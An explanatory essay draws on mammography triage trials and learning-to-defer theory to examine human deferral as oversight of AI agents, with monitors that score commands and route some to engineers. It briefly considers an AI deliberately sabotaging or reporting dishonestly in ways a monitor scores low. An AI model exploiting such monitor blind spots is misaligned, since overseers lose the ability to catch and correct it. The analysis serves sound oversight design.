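# What clinical triage evidence implies for human deferral as an oversight mechanism for advanced AI

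## What does it mean for an AI to defer to a person?

Deferral means that an AI system decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human reviewer. In breast cancer screening, software scores each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and in some trials that score determines how many radiologists, if any, examine the image. The same arrangement has been proposed for supervising AI systems, and is already used in places. Nobody can review everything such a system writes or does, so people review only what a filter refers to them.

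Breast cancer screening is a useful source of evidence because its researchers have collected quantitative data. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens. It also describes why screening programmes are under pressure. Many in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, which doubles the work, and experienced readers are getting scarce. Oversight of AI systems has a similar labour problem but very little such data. How far the clinical results apply to it depends on what the AI system, the reviewer and the threshold between them do in each setting.

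### One mammogram and one command

A woman of 58 has a routine screening mammogram. Software scores her images from 1 to 10, with a higher score meaning that cancer is more likely. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which radiologists read only mammograms scoring above a threshold of 7, according to CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*. If she scores 3, she is a cleared case, meaning that her result is recorded as normal and no radiologist opens the images. If she scores 9, the system defers to radiologists, who read the mammogram and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Radiologists read about a third of the exams with this threshold, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

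Now take an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. An engineer has asked it to speed up a slow database, and it proposes to delete a large table of old logs. Before the command runs, a monitor (usually a second AI model) reads the task and the command and scores how suspicious the command is, say from 0 to 100. If the threshold is 20 and the command scores 6, it runs at once and nobody sees it. If it scores 45, the agent has to wait for the engineer to approve or block it. She may have information that neither model was given, for instance that the company's lawyers have asked to keep those logs.

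Deferral follows the same steps in mammogram screening and in overseeing an AI agent, but the conditions differ. A mammogram can wait a few days for a reader, while an agent may issue hundreds of commands in an hour. Each woman's images are a separate case, whereas one harmful plan can be spread over twenty commands that each look routine. When the software clears a woman who has cancer, doctors often diagnose it later as an interval cancer, meaning one found between a negative screen and the next scheduled screen. A harmful command may never be discovered, and without that kind of follow-up nobody can work out how often the filter fails.

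### How many people still look

Sossavi and colleagues sort the screening studies by the AI's role: independent second reader, triage, or marking the image. For oversight, sorting them by how much human reading remains is more useful and gives a slightly different set of three categories.

The boldest arrangement lets the AI clear a case without any human reading it. The Córdoba strategy works this way, and in radiology such software is called a "rule-out" device. It appeals because radiologists spend nearly all their screening time on normal images, since more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Some versions add a second, upper threshold. In a Danish simulation that Sossavi and colleagues describe, exams scoring under 5 counted as normal, exams above 9.989 led straight to a recall,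 and two radiologists read only the exams in between. The equivalent in AI oversight is to let the log-deletion command run without human review, perhaps with an automatic block on the most alarming commands. Large platforms already moderate content in a similar way. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, describe an algorithm that filters out inappropriate posts that are easy to detect and leaves the others to human moderators.

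A more cautious use of AI can cut the number of radiologists reading an exam from two to one, so that a person still reads every exam. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, exams the AI scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and exams it scored 10 went to two, so the score set the number of readers before anyone had looked. GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen, simulated a different approach, which *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026). The AI's opinion replaced the second radiologist's only when it agreed with the first radiologist's. If they disagreed, the second radiologist's opinion was used. The counterpart in software would be a company that normally requires two engineers to approve each change an AI system makes to its code, but accepts one engineer plus a favourable score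 when the change looks minor.

The AI can also add a reading, which GEMINI tested in live screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against a recall but the AI favoured one, a person reviewed the exam again. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, exams above a set AI risk score went to the radiologists' consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. With an AI agent, engineers would review everything they reviewed before, and a monitor would then send some of the approved actions back to them.

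People use "AI-supported screening" for all of these arrangements, but they should be judged separately. Adding an AI reading to the radiologists' own means more work and is very unlikely to lose a cancer they would have found. Letting the AI clear exams that no person reads saves the most work, but nobody has a chance to catch the cancers it misses. Good results from an extra reading are therefore no evidence that leaving exams unread is safe. Likewise, a monitor's good performance alongside full human review is no evidence that it would be safe to drop the review.

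### Counting what a filter catches

Three measures recur throughout the clinical literature, and they are easiest to understand with real counts. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* covers 99,489 exams from BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme. It includes a hypothetical triage that removes exams scoring 1 to 5 from the radiologists' workload. Any counts the study does not report can be calculated by subtraction.

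| | Cancer found at screening | No cancer found at screening | All exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared (score 1–5) | 15 | 55,135 | 55,150 |
| Deferred (score 6–10) | 673 | 43,666 | 44,339 |
| All exams | 688 | 98,801 | 99,489 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are diseased (or, for an AI agent, harmful). Here it is 688 out of 99,489, about 0.7%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system catches. The triage passes 673 of the 688 cancers on to a radiologist, so its sensitivity is 97.8%, though the radiologist can still miss some of them. Negative predictive value is the share of cases called normal that are normal, which here is 55,135 of 55,150, or 99.97%. The triage would have missed 15 women with cancer, who make up 2.2% of the women with cancer but 0.03% of the women it cleared, so a reader's impression of the system will depend heavily on which percentage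 is reported.

The table's cancer column includes only cancers that screening found, not interval cancers. Any interval cancers among the cleared exams are therefore counted as normal results in the 55,135. Counting them as cancers would lower the negative predictive value, and probably the sensitivity too.

Raising the threshold reduces radiologists' reading but misses more cancers. If the Norwegian triage also cleared scores 6 and 7, it would spare radiologists another 15,297 exams and miss six more cancers. An earlier feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, found a worse tradeoff on a different set of exams: a threshold of 2 cut the reading by 17% and missed 1% of the cancers, while a threshold of 5 cut it by 47% and missed 7%.

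### When deferring is worth the cost

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the threshold at which a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate the result. Each wrong answer has a loss and each refusal has a fixed penalty, and the system should refuse whenever the expected loss from answering is larger than the penalty for refusing. If the loss for an error is 1 and the penalty for a refusal is 0.1, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% confident.

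Chow's rule has nobody on the receiving end of the refusal. Once a person takes over the case, that person's mistakes count as well, and the rule becomes:

*defer if the expected loss from the AI's answer > the reviewer's expected loss + the cost of review*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reading by a radiologist counts as a loss of 1, a missed cancer counts as a loss of 1,000, and the radiologist misses one cancer in five. Ignoring false alarms, if the system clears a woman with a 0.2% chance of cancer, the expected loss is 0.002 × 1,000 = 2. If it defers to the radiologist, the expected loss is 0.002 × 0.2 × 1,000 + 1 = 1.4, so it should defer. At a 0.1% chance, the expected losses are 1 for clearing her and 1.2 for deferring, so it should clear her. The break-even point is a 0.125% chance, or one woman in 800.

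In the Norwegian counts, the exams scoring 1 to 5 had a cancer rate of about 0.03%. If a missed cancer is as bad as 1,000 readings, that rate is far below break-even and clearing these exams is right. But if a missed cancer is as bad as 10,000 readings, break-even falls to 0.0125% and a radiologist should read every band of scores, including the lowest. No one has measured which ratio is correct. Franc and colleagues acknowledge that the harm of an error and the burden of a refusal often come in different units, and they analyse two alternatives that avoid comparing them directly. A designer can cap the error rate among the answered cases and answer as many as possible, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise the errors among them. They prove that both lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, a cut-off on expected loss.

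Screening researchers set thresholds by cancer detection or by workload, and both are legitimate. In Sossavi and colleagues' catalogue, an American team set its cut-off so that, on its validation data, every cancer the radiologists had caught would still reach them. A team in Malmö started from the workload and chose a score of 3 in advance because it would remove about half of the exams.

Every version of the rule needs a score that ranks cases correctly by risk. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition for a system that acts above a confidence threshold and otherwise falls back on an alternative such as manual review. Raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy on the cases the system handles itself only if its decisions are no more accurate in any band of cases below a cut-off than in the cases above it. A system that is often confidently wrong fails this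 condition.

Researchers added the reviewer's own errors to the mathematics fairly late. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty for refusing to answer with the loss incurred by whoever decides next, and called the result learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the unpigmented kind. Under a fixed penalty, it should pass those cases to the doctor. Once the doctor's errors count, the model should answer despite its uncertainty if the doctor is even worse at those cases, and defer more readily on conditions the doctor knows well. Mozannar and Sontag then showed how to train the classifier together with the component that decides when to defer, using samples of the expert's past decisions, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. If all errors carry equal losses and review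 carries no penalty, their rule is to defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the AI to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses the same rule and points out that the reviewer may have knowledge the classifier lacks, and so may beat even the best possible classifier. The engineer who knows about the lawyers and the logs is in that position. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI on every case would get no cases under this rule.

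### Accuracy, or a check

So far, the reason for sending a case to a person has been that the person is more likely to get it right, by enough to justify involving them. People who want human review of advanced AI systems often have another reason. They are unsure whether the system is pursuing what its developers intended or reporting honestly on its own work, and they want someone who can notice if it isn't and stop it. Deferral for accuracy and deferral as a check are easy to confuse because they can use the same score, threshold and reviewer.

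Deferring to improve accuracy and deferring as a check on the AI call for different choices, however. Consider a command with a suspicion score of 2 out of 100. If the goal is accuracy, showing it to the engineer wastes her time. As a check, she should still see a small random sample of such commands, because a monitor that can't detect some form of sabotage will give it a low score, and she could review high-scoring commands for years without discovering this. An engineer who is less accurate than the AI on average may also be valuable as a check, provided that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and the AI can't easily persuade her to change her mind. And if she catches one dishonest report, she has reason to doubt all the others from the same system. The deferral rule doesn't account for this because it adds up losses case by case.

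Clinical deferral was developed to improve accuracy and save radiologists' time. In the formulas from Chow onwards, the AI's errors are accidents whose frequency we can estimate from past cases. Screening programmes don't have to worry that their software scores a tumour low on purpose. Even in content moderation, where many users try to get material past the filter, nobody suspects the filter itself of making errors deliberately.

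In medicine, the radiologist's authority over AI software is something close to a check. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on AI, hold that a radiologist may accept or overrule the software's findings without explaining why in the report. Radiologists keep this authority in full when AI adds a reading, and one radiologist still has it when AI reduces the readers from two to one. When the software clears a case, the radiologist has the authority formally but no chance to use it, because they never open the images.

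## What have screening trials shown when AI decides what people read?

Four recent studies tried AI triage on women as they came in for screening, which is a harder test than scoring archived images. They differ mainly in how they handled the exams the software rated least suspicious. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, one radiologist read those exams instead of two. In AITIC, the trial in Córdoba, the AI strategy left them unread, but two radiologists also read every exam in the usual way. In PRAIM, a German study, radiologists read them with a "normal" tag attached. In GEMINI, the Aberdeen study, two people read every exam, and the researchers later calculated how much reading they could have saved. So no woman in any of the four studies received a normal result on the software's score alone.

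### From two readers to one

MASAI is the only randomised trial of the four. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored exams on a scale meant to put about a tenth of them at each score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The researchers kept the second reader only for exams scoring 10 because, according to The Hospitalist, cancer prevalence "increases sharply" at that score. Only 7.2% of exams scored 10, and radiologists' readings fell by 44%.

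*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, including interval cancers, in January 2026. Specificity, in the last row of the table, is the share of women without cancer who received a negative screening result.

| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
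|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether interval cancers would rise, since a cancer that the one remaining reader misses will often be diagnosed as an interval cancer. The rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values compatible with the data) of 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had set a noninferiority margin of 20%, meaning that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a larger rise than that. It passed narrowly, since the interval's upper limit was a rise of 18%. Allegretto describes the outcome as a reduction in interval cancers,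 but the trial doesn't show one, because the data are compatible with either a fall of about a third or a rise of 18%. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here counts interval cancers as misses, and the published rates work out at about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Some of that gap may be chance. Some of the extra cancers are probably ones that ordinary screening would have found at the next round, and those women could benefit from earlier treatment. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning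 cancers that would never have caused any trouble, and finding them raises measured sensitivity without helping anyone. Hernström and colleagues report two somewhat reassuring findings. Detection of low-grade in situ cancers (early growths confined to the milk ducts) did not increase, and the extra invasive cancers included aggressive types.

The single reading in MASAI also differed from each reading in ordinary double reading, because radiologists could see the risk score in their worklist before they opened an exam. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks over suspicious areas after finishing their own reading. Hernström and colleagues intended this as a "beneficial bias" that should lead readers to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk exams and overlook less on high-risk ones. Readers still used their own judgment. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the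 top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. However, the sole reader of a low-scoring exam knew before looking that there was probably nothing to see, and we can't tell from the trial how that affected her attention.

In MASAI, sixteen radiologists, all but two with more than five years' experience, read mammograms from one make of machine in a country that recalls few women. Dr Patel, one of the radiologists commenting on the results in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), questioned whether they apply in the United States, where a single radiologist typically reads each mammogram. The same objection applies to AI oversight. MASAI supports removing the second of two people, but when one engineer alone approves an agent's commands, any reduction would leave no human reviewer.

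In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues modelled a similar saving by letting the AI replace the second radiologist when it agreed with the first. Limiting this to agreements not to recall cut reading by 37% and kept every cancer that routine reading had found. Including agreements to recall cut reading by 44% but missed one cancer. The first radiologist had not seen the AI's opinion, so the human judgement was independent of the software, unlike in MASAI. But these results were calculated from the records of radiologists doing ordinary double reading. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully capture how readers would change their behaviour, and theirs assumes that a lighter workload doesn't affect accuracy.

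### From two readers to none

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, report the AITIC trial in Córdoba, which also used Transpara. Two radiologists with AI support read the exams that scored above 7, and no radiologist read the rest. In Malmö, an exam with a score of 7 still had one reader.

The trial included 31,301 women, and every woman's exam went through both the AI strategy and standard double reading. Because of this paired design, differences between two groups of women can't explain the results. The AI strategy needed 63.6% less reading. It also found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, an increase of 15.2% (confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%).

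Recalls also rose, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%. Allegretto wrote that recall achieved noninferiority, meaning that the increase stayed within the trial's preset margin, but the paper's abstract correctly reports that it did not. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, gives the margin as 5%. The relative increase in recalls was 14.8%, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%, so even the lowest value in that range exceeds the margin. The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the extra recalls found cancer about as often as the usual ones.

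Nearly all of the extra cancers detected and extra recalls were among women who had ordinary digital mammography. The others had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several X-rays. With mammography, the AI strategy cut reading by 62.1%, found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, it cut reading by 65.5%, but detection and recall changed little.

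The software cleared 19,917 exams, among which there were 11 known cancers, or about one per 1,800 exams. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis exams and two were in mammograms. With the number of cleared exams of each kind estimated from the workload figures, the rates were roughly one cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis exams and one per 5,400 mammograms. The counts are too small to give a precise ratio between these rates, but they suggest that a threshold that suits one kind of image may not suit another.

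These eleven cancers were found only because two radiologists had read the same exams. The count leaves out any cancer that both the software and the radiologists missed, and standard double reading misses many. In MASAI's control group, about a quarter of the cancers surfaced only after screening. Later follow-up in Córdoba can't show what interval cancer rate the AI strategy would have produced on its own, because standard reading had already found all eleven, some of which would probably have become interval cancers under that strategy.

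PRAIM examined the same question with a much larger and messier dataset. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software, made by Vara, tagged as "normal" the 56.7% of exams it rated highly unsuspicious. It also provided a safety net for the roughly 1.5% it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged one of those exams normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

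People still read the tagged exams, but quickly. The median reading time was 16 seconds for a tagged exam, 30 seconds for one with neither tag nor safety net, and 99 seconds for a safety-net exam. The viewer had a tab that showed only the tagged exams so that radiologists could read them faster. Radiologists using AI found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged exams, about one in 7,700. The software also scored the control group's exams, and radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 it rated normal, about one in 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists less attentive, but the cancer counts are small and the groups were not randomised. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled women with tagged exams slightly more often than those in the control group did (1.2% against 1.1%), whereas inattention would be expected to lower the recall rate.

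The lack of randomisation is a serious problem in PRAIM. Each radiologist chose, exam by exam, whether to use the AI viewer, and an exam counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers did. Some radiologists read the tagged exams in the AI viewer and then went back to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that the old software typically had. Eisemann and colleagues had not anticipated this and had to change their analysis plan. After weighting the exams to correct for it, they estimated detection at 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recall at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The raw recall rates were 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the correction. They tested the correction in several ways, including a placebo analysis that showed almost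 no effect, as it should have, but I trust PRAIM's recall result less than MASAI's.

Eisemann and colleagues also used existing records to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 15.0% fewer recalls. The calculation treats every tagged exam as normal, which removes the few cancers that radiologists had found in those exams from the AI group's total, along with all the false alarms. The minimum follow-up was 200 days, too short to count interval cancers, so the calculation does not count a cancer as missed by the software if a radiologist also missed it in a 16-second reading.

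### Clearing exams and helping readers

In AITIC, the software cleared low-scoring exams and helped radiologists read the others, and the 15% rise in detection is the net result of both. The paired design makes it possible to separate the two effects. According to OncoDaily, 24 cancers were found only by standard reading and 54 only by the AI strategy, and 11 of the 24 were in cleared exams. Clearing exams therefore missed 11 cancers that standard reading found, while AI-assisted reading of the remaining exams found 41 more than standard reading did (54 minus the other 13).

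| | Exams | Cancers found by standard reading | Cancers found by the AI strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1–7 (cleared by the AI) | 19,917 | 11 | 0 |
| Score 8–10 (deferred to radiologists) | 11,384 | 187 | 228 |
| All exams | 31,301 | 198 | 228 |

The software cleared exams containing 11 of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, a loss of 5.6%. AI support on the deferred exams then added 41 cancers, which accounts for the trial's success on detection. If the software had only cleared exams, and radiologists had read the rest as they did without it, detection would have fallen by slightly more than the trial's 5% margin. This is an estimate of the effect of clearing alone, because radiologists might have read better with only a third of the exams to get through.

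A programme can give its radiologists AI support without letting AI clear exams, so the relevant comparison is with two radiologists reading every exam with AI support. In Córdoba, they might have found about 239 of the known cancers instead of 228, but they would have needed 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each additional cancer. Whether clearing exams was the right choice depends on whether missing a cancer is worse than doing 3,600 extra readings, and the 15% rise in detection doesn't help answer that.

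The German counts support the same conclusion. In PRAIM's AI group, the 20 cancers in tagged exams were 1.2% of cancers found. The corresponding share in the control group was 2.1%, close to the 2.2% in the Norwegian triage with a threshold of 5. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting a safety-net alert. Eisemann and colleagues say these would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong, since the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Even so, the alerts probably added many more cancer detections than clearing the tagged exams would have lost.

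In GEMINI's live test, the AI flagged exams for extra review but did not clear any. Senior readers reviewed the 1,345 women's exams it flagged, 12.4% of the total. They recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. They dealt with 63% of the AI's suggestions in 30 seconds or less. The extra reviews increased the number of readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

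The study's headline result combines that live test with a simulation. In the primary workflow, which de Vries and colleagues chose in advance, detection rises by 10.4%, recall stays about the same and reading falls by up to 31%. The extra review in the live test found cancers in 11 women, which accounts for the 10.4% increase. The 31% reduction comes from the simulation and assumes that one person decides each disputed case. If three people decide, the reduction is 19%.

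MASAI can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the software's scores and marks. The researchers did not run the software on the control group's exams, so the published results can't be used to compare one reading of low-scoring exams with two readings of similar ones. Extra cancers found with the help of the scores and marks could have masked some that were missed because low-scoring exams had only one reader. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to adopt only the triage, but hardly at all to a screening programme that plans to adopt the whole package, which is what the researchers tested.

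The same confusion could easily arise in AI oversight. Suppose a company installs a monitor that clears low-scoring commands and highlights the risky line in each command it defers to engineers. The engineers then catch more bad commands than before. The company may conclude that clearing is safe, even though the highlighting caused all of the improvement and some bad commands now run without anyone reading them.

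### The conditions behind the results

MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can drop the second reader for most exams without a large rise in interval cancers, if experienced people still read every exam with the help of calibrated software. The evidence for leaving exams unread is weaker. In AITIC and PRAIM, radiologists found few cancers in the exams the software would clear. But none of the four studies followed women whose exams no person had read, so the number of interval cancers this would cause is still unknown.

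Conditions in these studies were also fairly stable. The MASAI researchers used a single version of the software at four neighbouring sites. In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues held off changes to the mammography machines during the study because earlier work had suggested such changes could affect the AI. Conditions varied more in PRAIM, with machines from five manufacturers and three updates to the AI models, but Vara monitored the software's predictions throughout.

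Women whose exams the AI did not score still had standard double reading. In Aberdeen, an IT fault kept 4,992 exams from reaching the AI, and the software could not read another 1,260 because they fell outside its intended use. In MASAI, the software failed on 342 exams. A monitor for an AI agent will sometimes fail too, and the equivalent safeguard is to hold every unscored command until an engineer has looked at it. With a fast agent, there will be strong pressure to let unscored commands run instead.

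AITIC's paired design is probably the easiest for an AI company to copy. The company's engineers would keep reviewing every command for a few months while the monitor recorded which ones it would have cleared. The company would then count how many of those the engineers had found to be bad. This would save no labour during the trial. It would also miss any harm the engineers didn't notice, and bad commands are much less familiar to them than breast cancer is to a radiologist.

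## Does pressure to save labour shrink human review?

The screening researchers reduced human reading and then measured the consequences. Outside a trial, an organisation may cut review because it has found that review adds little, or because reviewers are expensive and scarce. Fewer cases reach a person either way, so we can only distinguish these reasons by knowing what happens to the risk among the cleared cases, as an example with invented numbers shows.

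### When only the price of review rises

An AI agent issues 1,000 commands a day, and a monitor sorts them into four bands by risk. Each harmful command that runs costs the company $25,000. An engineer spends one minute on each command the monitor defers to her, and she catches four in five of the harmful ones. If a command has a 1 in 12,500 chance of being harmful, showing it to her saves an average of $25,000 × 0.8 ÷ 12,500 = $1.60. Under the deferral rule, the monitor should defer the command to her if a minute of her time costs less than $1.60.

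| Chance of harm | Commands per day | Average saving from one review | Review costs $1 | Review costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 600 | $0.20 | Cleared | Cleared |
| 1 in 12,500 | 250 | $1.60 | Deferred | Cleared |
| 1 in 4,000 | 100 | $5.00 | Deferred | Deferred |
| 1 in 500 | 50 | $40.00 | Deferred | Deferred |
| **Deferred per day** | | | **400** | **150** |

When the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, the monitor defers 400 commands a day to her. When the company gets busier and her time becomes worth $120 an hour on other work, deferrals fall to 150 a day, although the commands are as risky as before and she is as good at spotting the bad ones. The number of harmful commands that get through rises from 3.5 to 5.1 every hundred days.

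The company's choice makes sense by its own accounting, since the time it saves is worth more than the extra harm costs. But the lower deferral rate isn't evidence that the agent has become safer. Suppose instead that a minute of her time still costs $1, and a long audit shows that the 250 commands in the second band are only as risky as the 600 in the lowest. The company would again defer 150 commands a day, but clearing the second band would let through only 0.2 more harmful commands every hundred days, instead of 1.6.

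### A queue raises the price

Sending a case for review also causes more delay when reviewers have fallen behind. In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a system in which a language model answers some questions itself and defers others to experts, who work through a queue. They assume that the experts are always right, and they add a penalty to the deferral rule for the future delays that one more case in the queue will cause.

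In the example with $1 reviews, suppose that each minute a command spends with the engineer or in her queue costs $0.10 in lost work. Deferring a command when nothing is waiting costs $1.10. If six commands are ahead of it, it takes seven minutes to come back and deferring it costs $1.70, so the monitor should clear the whole second band. If 40 are ahead, deferring it costs $5.10 and the monitor should clear the third band too. The full model also counts delays to later arrivals, which would make the monitor clear commands with even fewer waiting. The monitor could therefore hold a command for approval when the queue is short but let an identical one run unreviewed when the queue is long.

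When the queue is full, the system in the model has to accept the AI's answer, however doubtful. That may be tolerable for a service that answers questions. A company running an agent can instead pause it until the engineer catches up, but that costs money too.

Saketos and colleagues also address a problem with any attempt to use evidence to reduce review. The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be correct, the system may overrate that level, start clearing its answers without review, and never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm first treats every confidence level as completely unreliable, and clears more cases only as finished reviews show that the AI can be trusted with them. They prove that the extra loss from learning this way grows only with the logarithm of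 the number of queries, if no level's accuracy is too close to the threshold.

### How much time screening would save

Staff shortages are often the stated reason for adopting AI in medicine. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* reports that about one in four consultant dermatologist posts in the UK is unfilled and calls the situation "unsustainable". Breast screening researchers also cite a shortage of radiologists, and their trials report reductions in radiologists' reading as a main result (44% in MASAI, 63.6% in Córdoba).

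AI can greatly reduce the time radiologists spend reading mammograms while reducing their total workload only slightly. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated what Norway would save if AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Reading time would halve, from 6.5 to 3.3 full-time years of work across the country's 16 breast centres, but this would be a drop from 9% to 4.5% of the radiologists' total work. The actual saving may be smaller, since the estimate allows a minute per reading and the median recorded time was 25 seconds.

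Extra recalls could also cancel the time saved, because each recalled woman takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. On Hovda and colleagues' assumptions, this would happen if the recall rate rose by about 1.7 percentage points. A rise of 0.7 points, as in Córdoba, would use up about two-fifths of the saving. Hovda and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be finding more cancers, which is a reason to use it but not to remove readers.

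### A signature and a second read

Review can also shrink while the number of reviewed cases stays the same. Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing denials in batches without opening the patients' files, after software had flagged a mismatch between the procedure and the diagnosis. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cost was a motive, because a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars and Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. Cigna disputes this account, saying that its medical directors do review the mismatches, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in the process, and that the process covers only about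 50 low-cost procedures, applies after treatment and uses no AI. The dispute is still in court, where the two sides were gathering evidence as of August 2026, according to a filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026). If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna could truthfully have reported that a doctor had signed every denial, and only the time per case would have revealed the problem.

At Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, the second human read was removed openly, and there were two reasons for removing it.

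Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's skin cancer service uses DERM, software made by Skin Analytics that assesses photographs of suspicious moles. During the pilot, a dermatologist employed by Skin Analytics checked every case that DERM would have discharged. Skin Analytics (2024) announced that this check would end because the pilot had proved the technology safe and effective. The hospital cites capacity, saying that letting DERM discharge patients by itself should free more than 30% of urgent skin cancer appointments.

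But when NIHR ARC KSS, a research collaboration in south-east England, evaluated a second read of this kind, it found that the check overturned 36% of DERM's proposed discharges, or 754 cases. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients anyway, so much of the caution was unnecessary. The check also found seven cancers, most of them low-risk basal cell carcinomas. It found about one cancer for every 300 cases checked, whereas reading the cleared mammograms in Córdoba would have taken about 3,600 readings per additional cancer. The comparison is rough, because the cancers differ in how dangerous they are and a skin check may take longer than a mammogram reading. Still, "safe" here means that someone judged it acceptable to miss those seven cancers in order to save the appointments.

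NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* ties review more closely to evidence. It advises hospitals to consider a second read when they first introduce the DERM software, and to drop it once they are confident in how the software works locally. But for patients with black or brown skin, it recommends keeping the second read throughout the three years of evidence gathering, because DERM has assessed fewer of them. Results so far look similar across groups, so the reason for the extra review is the limited data, and a cost calculation would not have led to it.

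### Code that nobody reads

AI is now creating a shortage of reviewers in software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

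The share of pull requests that people at this company reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but they reviewed more in total because volume grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, and the number people reviewed rose from 89 to roughly 211. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99, which is easy to overlook when looking only at the percentages.

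The volume of code seems to explain this better than any finding that the AI's code was safe. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is only weak evidence that the missing reviews would have added little, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a fault, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents.

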